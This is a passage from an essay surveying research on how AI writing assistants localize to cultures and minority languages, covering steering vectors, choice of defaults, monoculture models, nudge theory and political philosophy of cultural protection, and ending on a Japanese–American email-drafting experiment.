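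Steered texts in Bengali were about as varied as plain ones, and in the other languages they were only slightly less varied. But steering also localized less than naming the country did. In Bengali and Russian it achieved about 60 percent of the gain from naming the country, in Turkish 40 percent and in French 25 percent. The steered texts may have stayed varied partly because they contained less of the culture. A fairer test would increase α until steering produced as many local answers as naming the country, and then compare the variety.

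According to the abstract, steering also reduces stereotypes. In Turkish, GPT-4o rated the text as more stereotypical in 22 percent of comparisons when the country was named and in 10 percent with steering. The share fell from 16 to 9 percent in Russian, hardly changed in Bengali, and rose from 19 to 27 percent in French. The margins of error are 6 to 9 points, so most of these differences are uncertain. Model judges can also be badly wrong about a culture, as they were about the Xichangana stories.

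Steering sometimes produced answers from the wrong culture. When the researchers asked for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the *dabke*, which the model described as a dance from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced *Bharatanatyam*, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

Veselovsky and colleagues also averaged the vectors for several countries and tested the result on a country they had left out. This raised the share of local answers from 55 to 69 percent in Russian, but only from 60 to 64 percent in French. Such a "universal" vector could help with languages that have no vector of their own. It may work partly by making answers less American, although it also helped when there were five countries to choose from. The researchers consider the evidence preliminary.

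A steering vector controls how strongly the model localizes, but someone still has to choose the culture. The experiment paired Bengali with Bangladesh and French with France, so the same setup would steer a Bengali speaker in Kolkata toward Bangladesh and a French speaker in Dakar toward France. No users took part, and the researchers recommend a study with people from the cultures concerned. The models tested are also old, and OpenAI removed one of them, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

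### Alternatives to a fixed default

One alternative to assuming a culture is to ask the user. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about the user's city and 32 percent of those about the user's name, but only 4 to 9 percent of those about customs and food. Declining is sensible when the question is where a stranger lives, but a refusal leaves the user to work out what information was missing. If the model asks "Is this for readers in Dhaka or Kolkata?" instead, she knows what to add.

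Too many questions would be tiresome, so a system needs some way to decide when a guess is good enough. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, b the benefit if it is, and c the harm if it isn't. Guessing is better than giving an answer that fits no particular culture when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right one does good, p has to be above two-thirds to justify guessing. The wrong form of address in a letter to a grandmother could do much more harm than the wrong dish in a bedtime story. One weakness of the rule is that it lets gains for some users outweigh losses for others. In the earlier example, a p of 80 percent would justify guessing every time, so the same 20 percent of users would always lose. The system can reduce this problem by remembering corrections, so that p reflects the person and not only the language.

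The model can also mirror the user's own variety of a language. If she writes "colour", the model uses British spelling, and if she uses a dialect word, the model keeps it. The model doesn't have to guess where she comes from, so mirroring suits migrants and bilingual people better than a default based on location. It may also support a minority language, since the Catalan survey found that few speakers keep using Catalan once the other person answers in Spanish.

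Mirroring doesn't help with the pumpkin, though, and a six-word request reveals little about anyone's style. People also write hurried notes to a chatbot even when they want a formal letter back. A model may copy a learner's mistakes as if they were dialect, or exaggerate a real dialect until it reads like mockery. And it can mirror only the varieties it writes well, which rules out many of the smallest ones.

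Offering several versions works well for short answers. "Orange in the United States, usually green in Japan" takes one line and doesn't assume which culture the user has in mind. But three versions of a wedding speech take three times as long to read, and the model still has to decide which cultures to include. If it offers versions in the French of France, Canada and Belgium, a user in Dakar still doesn't get one in the French spoken in Senegal.

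A visible setting gives the user the most control. ChatGPT already has a Personalization menu where, according to OpenAI, people can choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. A similar setting for language variety would let a Sutsilvan speaker choose Sutsilvan once and stop correcting the model. But the setting would have to include Sutsilvan, and many people never open such menus. The woman from Dhaka would also need to change the setting between the letter to her aunt and the one to her landlord.

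Mirroring seems the best starting point for most writing, because it relies on evidence the user has just supplied. A setting can override it, and the model can ask or offer alternatives when a mistake would matter.

### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI also favours evidence from the user in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because the best way to respond depends on the user's language, culture and individual preferences. The company treats users' feedback and context as the evidence for those preferences.

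The new version also limits how a model should use that context. The blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model should adjust to what it has learned about a user without overgeneralizing, and should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request or ask for clarification. Infobae gives the example of someone comparing job offers who once mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may consider this preference if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. A model could treat culture the same way, for example by telling a user that it wrote a letter in the Bengali of Bangladesh and can change that.

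A model shouldn't secretly slant its answers based on what it knows about a user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has called himself a committed Democrat and should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he asks for a partisan view. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't put a festival in every story for someone who once mentioned a Ghanaian grandmother. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect these aims, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

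OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out a separate policy for versions of ChatGPT for particular countries. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of its facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must indicate in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information added.

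This distinction is useful for disputed history or politics, where a government might want a more flattering account, but less useful for cultural expression. Pumpkins are orange in some places and green in others, so answering "green" instead of "orange" changes the substance of the answer without making it false. A story's plot is neither tone nor fact, and the policy gives no guidance on whether localization may change it.

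The policy also does not specify who decides what counts as local. OpenAI presents the programme as a response to governments that want AI adapted to their countries, and it is testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. Governments usually work in a national standard language, but Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority and speakers of Võro in the south-east. A model therefore cannot infer from the curriculum which language a student speaks at home.

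## Does one default per culture keep variety within it?

Even if an assistant correctly assumes that a user lives in Senegal, it still has to choose one style for people who write differently. One person in Dakar may keep close to Parisian French, while her colleague mixes in a lot of Wolof. If the assistant uses the same style for both, it may keep Senegalese French distinct from the French of France but reduce within-group variety, the differences in expression among members of one culture.

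*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshrestha and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical framework that helps separate these two effects. The paper applies it to a single population of writers, but it also works for several cultures.

### How a writer settles between two styles

The framework describes a style by how often someone uses particular words or constructions. For a single dialect word, let r be the rate at which a writer would like to use it and q the rate at which the assistant uses it. Each time she works with the assistant, she moves part of the way toward a mixture of the two. In the long run she settles at

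p = (1 − λ)r + λq

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the strength of the pull to conform. At 0 she ignores the assistant's style, and at 1 she adopts it completely.

Suppose she would like to use the word 60 percent of the time, the assistant uses it 10 percent of the time, and λ is 0.5. She will settle at 35 percent. If she covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, her rate falls from 60 percent to 55, 51, and then about 48 percent in the first three steps. Someone who adapts more slowly takes longer to reach the same rate.

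For two writers with the same assistant and the same λ, subtracting one formula from the other gives

p₁ − p₂ = (1 − λ)(r₁ − r₂)

The assistant's style, q, cancels out, so only λ determines how much of the difference between two people remains. A more accurate default for their culture therefore can't preserve more of it.

### Two groups and four kinds of default

The following example is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Three writers in group A prefer to use a local form at rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three writers in group B prefer rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. λ is 0.5 for all six writers.

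| Default | Group A | Group B | Gap between group averages | Range within each group | Average difference between any two writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 for everyone | 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Each group's average (0.6 and 0.2) | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Exaggerated (1 and 0) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
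| Each writer's own rate | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

With one default for everyone, the groups become more alike, and so do the members of each group. Agarwal and colleagues found roughly this when Indians and Americans wrote with the same assistant. Giving each group its own average as the default restores the whole gap between the groups but none of the range within them. The writer in group A who prefers 0.4 now uses the local form more than she would like, and the one who prefers 0.8 uses it less than he would like.

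Exaggerated defaults widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.7 and raise the average difference between any two of the six writers by more than a third. Researchers who pooled all six would therefore conclude that the assistant had made writing more diverse, although each group had lost half its range.

A classifier that predicts a writer's group could mislead researchers in the same way. Without an assistant, a writer who uses the form at a rate of 0.4 could belong to either group. With either kind of group default, the two groups no longer overlap, so the classifier would become more accurate. A drop in accuracy was good evidence of homogenization in the Indian and American experiment, but a rise wouldn't show that members of a culture were freer to write as they liked.

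An assistant can match group A's average of 60 percent exactly and still not suit the people who prefer 40 or 80. Matching a population's proportions had the same limit for Sutsilvan speakers.

### Assistants that learn from their users

Thejaswi and colleagues show that if λ is the same for everyone, a shared assistant retrained on what its users write ends up at the weighted average of their preferred styles, with more weight for those who supply more of the text. In the example, equal weights would move the shared default from 0.1 to 0.4. Group A would settle at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and group B at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. This suits group A better, but the gap between the groups and the range within each would still be 0.2. If group B supplied 90 percent of the text, the default would reach only 0.24, so a small group would benefit less.

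When λ differs between writers, retraining can change the spread of styles as well as the average. Writers who conform least then have extra influence, because more of their own style reaches the training data.

Personalization preserves more. In this version, each user has a separate assistant that learns partly from her own writing and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the share that comes from her own writing, the fraction of the differences between people that survives is

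η = (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.5, half of each difference remains when ρ is 0, three-quarters when ρ is two-thirds, and all of it when ρ is 1. A developer could also replace "everyone" with the user's own culture. With ρ at two-thirds, this would leave the example's gap at 0.4 and each range at 0.3. That is a reasonable compromise when the assistant has only a little of the user's writing.

The researchers also simulated 100 writers with random styles and values of λ. Their measure of variety, on which 0 means everyone writes alike, began at about 0.175. With personal assistants, it ended at 0.057 when ρ was 0 and at 0.171 when ρ was 1. These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Variety was lowest after about five steps and then partly recovered, probably because all the personal assistants start out identical. A one-session experiment could therefore overstate how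 much a personal assistant reduces variety in the long run.

### The price of monoculture

People also have some choice about how much to conform, so the paper next lets writers choose λ for themselves. They gain from being close to the assistant's style, which readers find clear and polished (weight b). They lose something by leaving their own style (weight c), and they value being different from other writers (weight θ). If the weights are the same for everyone and b is greater than θ, each writer's best choice is

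λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

A distinctive writer also makes the people around her more distinctive, but she ignores this benefit when choosing how much to conform. The level of conformity that is best for the group has 2θ in place of θ, and is 0 if b is no greater than 2θ. It is therefore lower than the level individuals choose whenever they conform at all and value distinctiveness.

The price of monoculture is the variety under the best choice for the group, divided by the variety when people choose for themselves. Variety means the average squared difference between writers. With b = 2, c = 1 and θ = 1, each writer chooses λ = 0.5, although they would all be better off if everyone chose 0. Halving every difference divides its square by four, so the price is 4. If nobody cares about being distinctive, θ is 0 and the price is 1, which means that convergence leaves the group no worse off. The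 price can become arbitrarily high when people care much more about standing out than about keeping their own style.

In this framework, a writer who keeps her own style still loses something, because she has less to contrast with as others give up their peculiarities. The framework also leaves out the loss to readers, who may value variety without writing anything themselves.

This result assumes that each writer departs from the assistant's style in an unrelated direction, which fits minority cultures poorly. Members of a culture often depart from it in the same direction, for instance by all using a dialect word more than the assistant does. An appendix to the paper shows that one person's conformity to the assistant can then increase the contrast between that person and another. People may also want to sound like their neighbours, since a dialect word signals belonging only if others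 use it too, and the framework includes no reward for that. The price of monoculture is therefore more relevant to novelists who want to stand out than to villagers who want to sound like each other.

### Resistance, changing tastes and old habits

The framework also leaves out people who react against an assistant, because λ can't be negative. A speaker who finds an exaggerated version of her dialect embarrassing might use less of it than before. With λ at −0.25, a preferred rate of 0.6 and a default of 1, her rate would settle at 0.5. It's unclear how common this is, partly because researchers have seldom studied when and why people using AI to help them write decline the wording a model offers, as *Nonslop* (2026) points out.

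The framework also assumes that preferences don't change. If people gradually come to like what they have been writing, r moves toward p and the pull starts again from there. In the example, a range of 0.4 would shrink to 0.2, then 0.1, and eventually almost to nothing. But a change in taste may also be welcome. A teenager who knows few local words might meet some in an assistant's suggestions and decide to keep them, and the change in her style wouldn't by itself be a loss.

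A personal default "equal to r" is also harder to provide than the table suggests. The assistant has a record only of what a user has written, perhaps with AI help and mostly to her landlord, not of how she would like to write. If it learned from messages in which she used a local form 20 percent of the time, and she would now prefer 60 percent, the default would pull her back toward her old habit and she would settle at 40 percent.

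Finally, λ may be larger for some groups, such as people who never learned to write their language at school. If λ were 0.75 for group A, the group's range would shrink to 0.1, however well the developer had chosen the default. Nobody yet knows realistic values of λ, which researchers would have to estimate from real writers.

### How varied is a model's version of one culture?

No experiment seems to have given people culture-specific assistants and then measured the variety within each culture. But several studies have measured the variety in what models write for a named culture, which gives an idea of the defaults people would get.

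Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about five subjects, such as death and success. They named one of five countries or none, and told the model to avoid clichés. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 compared it to a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside into the sky. The image is authentic, since it comes from Indian philosophy, but an Indian poet who asked for a metaphor for death would get it most of the time. The metaphors for success in India varied more, and included stepwells, handwoven cloth and musical training. Naming a culture narrowed the output for some subjects but not all. The study covers one model and has no human metaphors for comparison.

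School materials show a similar narrowing. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, had three models from 2025 adapt 60 English mathematics problems for speakers of seven languages, including Sindhi and Sicilian. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when many names, foods or places appear about equally often and low when a few dominate. Average entropy fell for all 21 combinations of language and model. Most of the change was in people's names, where entropy fell by 2.64 bits, equivalent to having about a sixth as many equally common names. The study compared the adaptations with the English originals, so it doesn't show that local teachers would have used a wider range.

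A default can also reflect only the largest part of a group. The prompts in that study specified Bengali-speaking students in India, but the models used Bangladesh's currency, the taka, in 77 of 101 cases. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions when prompted in Arabic, compared with 46.5 percent in English. Writing to a model in the local language could therefore hide differences among the people who speak it.

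Training on answers from many countries doesn't necessarily preserve variety within each culture. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers to the World Values Survey and had them answer as people of particular countries, ages and backgrounds. After training, the models' answers matched those of real respondents more closely, mainly because the models chose the most popular option more often. On average they used little more than one option per question, while real respondents used 3.61. Skobelev and colleagues got better results from training on survey answers, but they measured variety differently.

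These models distinguished poorly between countries as well as between individuals. The paper's main diversity score, which compares simulated people from different countries, was below 11 for every trained model and 37.9 for humans. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found the same tendency in larger models. They asked four, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. On average, the estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as those in a survey of more than 25,000 people.

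So the exaggerated defaults in the example are only one possibility. If an assistant's defaults were 0.5 and 0.3, half the actual gap between groups A and B, the gap in their writing would shrink to 0.3, and each group's range would still halve. An assistant could also make both mistakes at once, exaggerating cultural differences by putting too many festivals in its stories while understating differences in politeness.

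*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for minority languages. It compared 23 open models with human volunteers in 13 languages, including Basque and Catalan. Each model answered every question 50 times, and about three people answered each question. In every language, a single model's answers were more alike than those of different people, with an average similarity of 0.857 compared with 0.657. Comparing one model with several people is uneven, but answers from different models were also more alike than the human answers in every language except Basque.

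Models that translated better into a language tended to write less varied text in it, even after the researchers excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language. This is only a correlation, and Basque was the only low-resource language in the study, but it suggests that developers who improve a model's Basque should check whether its answers become more alike. They could also check whether the model treats regions differently. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) makes this possible for Igbo by labeling its test questions as concerning Imo or Ebonyi, two Nigerian states where Igbo people live.

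## When does removing a pressure become nudging?

An assistant could write excellent Igbo, distinguish the speech of Imo from that of Ebonyi, and still lead a writer from Ebonyi to sound more typical of her region than she otherwise would. One reader might conclude that the assistant had freed her from the pressure to use English or standard Igbo, and another that it had pushed her toward a stereotype. Deciding between them requires knowing how she would have written without its influence, and there are several ways to define that.

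### Nudges and defaults

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which people make a decision its choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or greatly changing its cost. It must also be easy to avoid. For example, a cafeteria nudges people when it puts fruit at eye level, but not when it bans junk food.

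*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists defaults first among its tools for people who design choices. A default can influence people even if changing it takes only a few seconds. They may not notice that they have a choice, or may keep putting off the change. They may also take the default as advice, especially if they doubt their own judgment. Many people also have no firm preference of their own. *Libertarian Paternalism*, an online introduction to the theory, includes this lack of stable preferences among the theory's main assumptions, particularly for unfamiliar choices.

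Defaults can influence a writer many times in a single text, because writing even a letter involves hundreds of decisions, compared with one for joining a retirement plan. Few writers want to reconsider every word. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, participants accepted only a minority of the suggestions, yet these made up about half of the finished text.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves", a condition quoted in Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*. This condition would justify a writing tool that by default saves a writer from spelling mistakes she would regret, but not one that steers her toward old words to keep them alive for her grandchildren, unless she wants that too. *Nudge, Choice Architecture, and Libertarian Paternalism*, a critical review of the theory, points out that the theory lets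 a government arrange people's choices to reach the government's own goals. A culture ministry or an AI company could do the same with a writing tool.

The main worry about writing tools is that they nudge writers toward an expected form, such as including a festival in a Ghanaian story. But a nudge has to change what someone does, so we need a baseline for comparison before we can call a suggestion a nudge.

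### One idiom and four baselines

Suppose a woman in Taipei grew up hearing Hakka from her grandmother but went to school in Mandarin. She is a heritage speaker, someone who learned a language at home while another dominated outside it, and her Hakka vocabulary is small. She asks an assistant for help with a birthday message to her grandmother. The assistant suggests an old idiom about gratitude that she has never heard, and she accepts it.

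The first possible baseline is what she would have written unaided, probably a plain sentence of thanks with a Mandarin word or two. The idiom differs from that, so by this baseline the assistant has influenced her. But a dictionary or an aunt reading over her shoulder would have influenced her in the same way. This baseline also treats her small vocabulary as natural, although years of schooling in Mandarin helped to keep it small.

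Her unaided message, then, shouldn't be regarded as her true voice. In *Multiculturalism*, a collection of essays, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah rejects both the idea that each person has an authentic core to dig out and the idea that people can invent any self they like. He says they choose from a "tool kit of options" that their culture and society provide. Her school included very little Hakka among those options. Even so, the unaided baseline has the practical advantage that researchers can observe it.

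Another baseline is what the writer would endorse on reflection, which is close to Thaler and Sunstein's condition. She would need to know what the idiom means, whether it sounds warm or quaint, and perhaps that the assistant offers it to almost everyone who thanks a grandmother in Hakka. By this baseline, the same suggestion helps a writer who would still use the idiom, by giving her an option she lacked, but nudges one who would drop it on learning that her cousin had sent the same line.

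Nobody can observe what she would think with full information. Researchers could ask her a year later, but by then she may have grown fond of the idiom because the assistant kept offering it. If she had no settled preference to begin with, there may be no earlier answer to recover.

A third baseline is what the community practised before AI. If her grandmother's generation used the idiom, the assistant seems to be restoring its use. But Hakka was declining well before chatbots appeared. Most people her age might have known the idiom in 1950 and hardly any in 2020, so whether the assistant is restoring it depends on the year chosen, and the arrival of AI is a poor reason for choosing one. With a fixed date, every later invention also counts as a departure, including the slang that young Hakka speakers made up themselves.

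The last baseline is what members of the community typically write now. If Hakka speakers of her age mostly use plain words and borrow freely from Mandarin, the idiom makes her writing less like theirs. By this standard, an assistant that filled her message with common Mandarin loanwords would be neutral, although Mandarin's dominance is one reason they are common. The answer also depends on whether "members" means elderly people in a Hakka district or young people in Taipei. Once many members write with assistants, what they typically write will also reflect the assistants' influence.

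The reflective baseline is the best guide to whether the idiom was a nudge in the harmful sense, because the complaint is that people end up with words they wouldn't have chosen. Her unaided writing is incomplete evidence of what she would have chosen. Her community's past and present writing matters for a different reason, because it determines how the idiom will sound to her grandmother.

### Should a culture be secure?

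Some people would accept a degree of nudging if it kept Hakka alive. In the 1990s, philosophers debated a similar question about governments.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended the aim behind Quebec's language laws. The laws barred French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on other languages but accepted that Quebec could require French on every sign if it allowed other languages beside the French.

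Taylor thinks Quebec's language policies are meant to do more than keep French available to anyone who wants it, the way a government protects clean air. He writes that they "actively seek to create members of the community" by making sure that future generations will still want to speak French. In his view, a liberal society may pursue such a goal if it respects people who don't share it and protects fundamental rights such as free speech and due process. He considers the choice of language on a shop sign a lesser matter that a government may restrict for a strong reason.

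Taylor's contrast applies to the assistant. When it writes good Hakka on request, it provides a resource, like clean air, but if it works old idioms into messages so that young people will learn them, it is trying to create members of the community. Taylor's argument suggests that nudging isn't always wrong, though he was defending policies that a society adopts through its own politics. A company that guesses a user's culture and decides what would be good for that culture doesn't have that political mandate.

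Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who replied to Taylor in the same collection, objects to treating the protection of cultures as a "preservation of species". He argues that a tradition normally continues because it convinces the people who grow up in it, and that a state that guarantees its survival takes away their freedom to accept or reject it. He does accept that a state can make it possible for a culture to continue, and he thinks equal rights can require subsidies, infrastructure and powers of self-administration.

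If the woman in Taipei doesn't understand the idiom, she can't judge the tone of the sentence she is approving. The assistant would give her a real choice by translating the idiom and offering a plainer alternative.

Habermas also describes how help for a disadvantaged group can end up constraining it. Welfare policies meant to compensate women for the burdens of pregnancy and divorce relied on broad generalizations about women's lives and reinforced traditional gender roles. He proposes that the people affected argue publicly about which differences matter. A developer who adds old idioms for Hakka speakers as a group could make the same mistake as those policies. Habermas observes that immigrant cultures often revive traditions at first and then develop a way of life that is neither traditional nor assimilated. Hakka speakers aren't recent immigrants in Taiwan, but the young woman's mixture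 of Hakka and Mandarin could likewise be a new way of speaking that doesn't need repair.

Appiah agrees with Taylor that a society can't avoid passing on values, because children don't start with values of their own. But he doubts that one generation has the right to try to bind its descendants to a culture indefinitely. He compares this to parents pressing their daughters into arranged marriages, and he thinks Quebec goes too far if it requires French-speaking parents to have their children taught in French.

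Appiah also worries about what he calls scripts, the stories a society offers about how a certain kind of person lives. He considers it a great improvement that Black and gay Americans replaced humiliating scripts with proud ones. But the new scripts still bring expectations about the proper way to be Black or gay, and he asks whether one kind of tyranny has given way to another. He would like people to be able to treat these identities as personal, meaning "not too tightly scripted".

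Although a single idiom in a birthday message is hardly a script, grandmothers may begin to expect it if the assistant offers it to every Hakka user. A plain thank-you may then seem cold or not very Hakka. This would put pressure even on people who refused the suggestion or never used the assistant. Researchers would miss this effect with any of the four baselines if they looked only at whether each user was happy with her own message.

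### A tool that forbids nothing

In *Politics in the Vernacular*, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka draws a distinction that might separate protection from pressure. External protections defend a group against decisions of the larger society, while internal restrictions defend it against its own members, for instance when they stop following its customs. Kymlicka thinks liberals can support external protections as long as the group doesn't use them to dominate others, but should be sceptical of internal restrictions.

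The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Quebec's limits on English as a restriction on non-members. Its example of a restriction on members is a rule of the Pueblo, a Native American people, that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. But the two types can overlap. As Taylor describes it, Quebec's school law also bound French speakers, who couldn't choose an English-language school for their children.

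Kymlicka's distinction between external protections and internal restrictions is useful here if we ask whose behaviour a measure is meant to change. Stopping an assistant from replacing Hakka words with Mandarin ones changes the tool and lets writers carry on as before, so it resembles an external protection. If the developer makes the assistant favour old idioms, the aim is to change how people write. That pushes in the same direction as an internal restriction, but without the force. The distinction doesn't literally fit a writing tool, because Kymlicka is concerned with limits on basic civil and political rights, and nobody loses freedom of speech when an assistant suggests an idiom.

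The same feature can both remove a pressure and nudge. A Romansh spelling checker could protect Sutsilvan words from the larger idioms by not marking them as errors, but also underline every word borrowed from Sursilvan. Someone who grew up between Sutsilvan and Sursilvan would benefit from the protection but have to put up with the underlining.

Kymlicka notes that some liberals accept internal restrictions if members have an effective right to leave the group. For an assistant, the equivalent is being able to turn the feature off. But if the woman in Taipei can get rid of the old idioms only by switching to Mandarin, she also loses help with Hakka. A separate setting for formal or old-fashioned wording would let her turn off the idioms and keep that help.

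Someone outside the tool can also put pressure behind its suggestions. If a teacher deducts a mark for every word the checker underlines, a pupil can no longer ignore the underlining, so the same software no longer works as a nudge in that classroom.

### Is any default neutral?

People who favour local defaults can answer that every default influences writers, so a local one adds no new kind of influence. Rabin's summary of *Nudge* applies this reasoning to choices in general: somebody has to arrange them, and the only question is how to do it well. An assistant has to choose some words for its answer, so it already influences a Hakka speaker if it gives her standard Mandarin unless she objects.

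Kymlicka makes a parallel argument about states. In the United States, schools must teach children English, most immigrants have to learn it to become citizens, and government jobs in effect require it. Some theorists still treat the country as a model of cultural neutrality, since its constitution names no official language. Kymlicka concludes that minorities shouldn't have to justify departing from a neutrality that never existed, and that the better question is why they shouldn't have the same means of supporting their language as the majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argues from equality that minorities are entitled to special protections because they have less access to their own culture than members of the majority have to theirs.

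Letting a model use whatever is most common in its data is not neutral either. Mwesigwa (2025) argues in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* that language models favour frequent expressions, and that people then confuse what is statistically probable with what is culturally appropriate. The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The confusion Mwesigwa describes is real, although the metaphor is slightly misleading because much of the narrowing comes from tuning after the initial training.

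His argument also counts against many local defaults. Developers who define a culture and then store the definition in a dataset risk stereotyping the people they meant to represent. Mwesigwa would replace the question "what is culture?" with "when is culture?", so that researchers look at the situations in which a practice means something. A list can record that an idiom is Hakka, but the writer also needs to know whether it suits the message, because an idiom that belongs in a message to a grandmother would be strange in a note to a plumber.

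Mwesigwa also follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people from different cultures could not communicate unless they had something in common. The task is then to see how shared practices relate to particular ones. For example, thanking one's grandmother is probably close to universal, while the idiom is one way of doing it. An assistant could safely assume that the woman wants to express gratitude without assuming that she wants the old style. Mwesigwa's short position paper contains no experiment and doesn't explain how to turn his question into a test.

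No default is neutral, but that isn't enough to justify a local default, because the same argument would justify an insulting caricature. Defaults influence people to different degrees and in different directions. A Mandarin default and an old-fashioned Hakka default could both move the woman away from the plain Hakka she would have preferred, so replacing one with the other wouldn't necessarily help her. An idiom that the assistant offers once influences her less than a tool that rewrites every message. It also matters whether she can see the change, understand it, and reject it without losing the rest of the help.

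The need to choose something is also a good reason for an assistant to use local spelling and vocabulary, but a poor reason to give a story a local plot. Kymlicka describes the culture that a modern state promotes as thin, because it consists of a common language and common institutions and leaves people to differ in religion, family customs and ways of life. A state can do without an official religion, but it can't run schools without a language. Similarly, an assistant can easily write a story without a festival, but it has to choose a language and a spelling. The setting falls in between, since most stories have to happen somewhere.

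### When a member disagrees with the community

If a company shouldn't choose the default, the community could. Suppose a Hakka association maintains the assistant's list of preferred words, much as the staff of Maluk Timor do for Tetun. The association prefers old Hakka words to Mandarin loanwords. But a young songwriter uses the loanwords because her friends do, and half of her jokes depend on them.

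The association has a reasonable case. Each loanword that replaces a Hakka word makes the Hakka word harder to learn, and the assistant may reach more young people than any evening class. Taylor's defence of collective goals would support the association, provided it respected people who disagreed. But Hakka is the songwriter's language too. Kymlicka rejects restricting members' basic rights to keep a culture pure or authentic, and Habermas believes that cultures survive by drawing strength from criticism and even from people who break away. Her songs might do more to interest teenagers in Hakka than the list does.

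In this case, both sides can have most of what they want. The association can set the default, and the songwriter needs to change it only once for the assistant to stop treating her loanwords as mistakes. The association shouldn't be able to prevent her from changing the default or see what she chooses.

A community has a stronger claim over what it contributes to the training data than over what its members write. If the songwriter wants to quote a ritual chant that the community has kept out of that data, the assistant can't supply it. By declining to share the chant, the community limits what she can do with the assistant, but it doesn't stop her from writing the song.

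It is also unclear who may speak for the community. Under a membership rule like the Pueblo one, the children of some women would have no say in decisions about a language they might have spoken all their lives. An association of fluent elders might overlook the woman in Taipei because she speaks so little Hakka. Yet the default affects her more than it affects the elders, because a fluent speaker can replace an idiom they dislike, while she would have to trust the assistant or go back to Mandarin. Habermas's demand that the people affected take part in the discussion would include her, even if she had to speak partly in Mandarin.

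## Do adapted assistants move people toward expected forms?

A recent experiment comes close to the situation of the invented woman in Taipei. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. In the earlier experiment with Indian and American writers, everyone had the same assistant. Here, each person wrote one email unaided, one with a draft in the style usual in their own country, and one with a draft in the style usual in the other. Comparing the emails can show whether a draft in their own country's style makes people write more in that style than they do unaided.

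### Three emails to a supervisor

The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished low-context communication, in which people put their meaning into words, from high-context communication, in which the reader infers much of it from the relationship and the situation. Researchers usually place the United States toward the low-context end and Japan toward the high-context end.

The participants wrote three emails to a supervisor they had supposedly known for years, asking for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, objecting to a change in how a project collected data, and turning down a new assignment. They wrote their first email without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a ready-made draft, direct for one email and indirect for the other, and then edit it, send it as it was or ignore it. The researchers rotated the three situations and varied whether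 the direct or indirect draft came first. The Japanese participants wrote in Japanese and saw translations of the same drafts.

In the direct draft of the wedding email, the writer says that missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me". In the indirect draft, the writer apologizes five times, once for making a "selfish request".

To score the emails, the researchers translated the Japanese ones into English. A bilingual coder then counted 20 kinds of marker, including hedges, apologies, polite request forms and phrases that leave the decision to the supervisor. The score is the number of markers per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails scored significantly higher than the American ones. The table shows how far each group's average score moved from its unaided level.

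| Draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect and apologetic | +0.23 | +4.90 |

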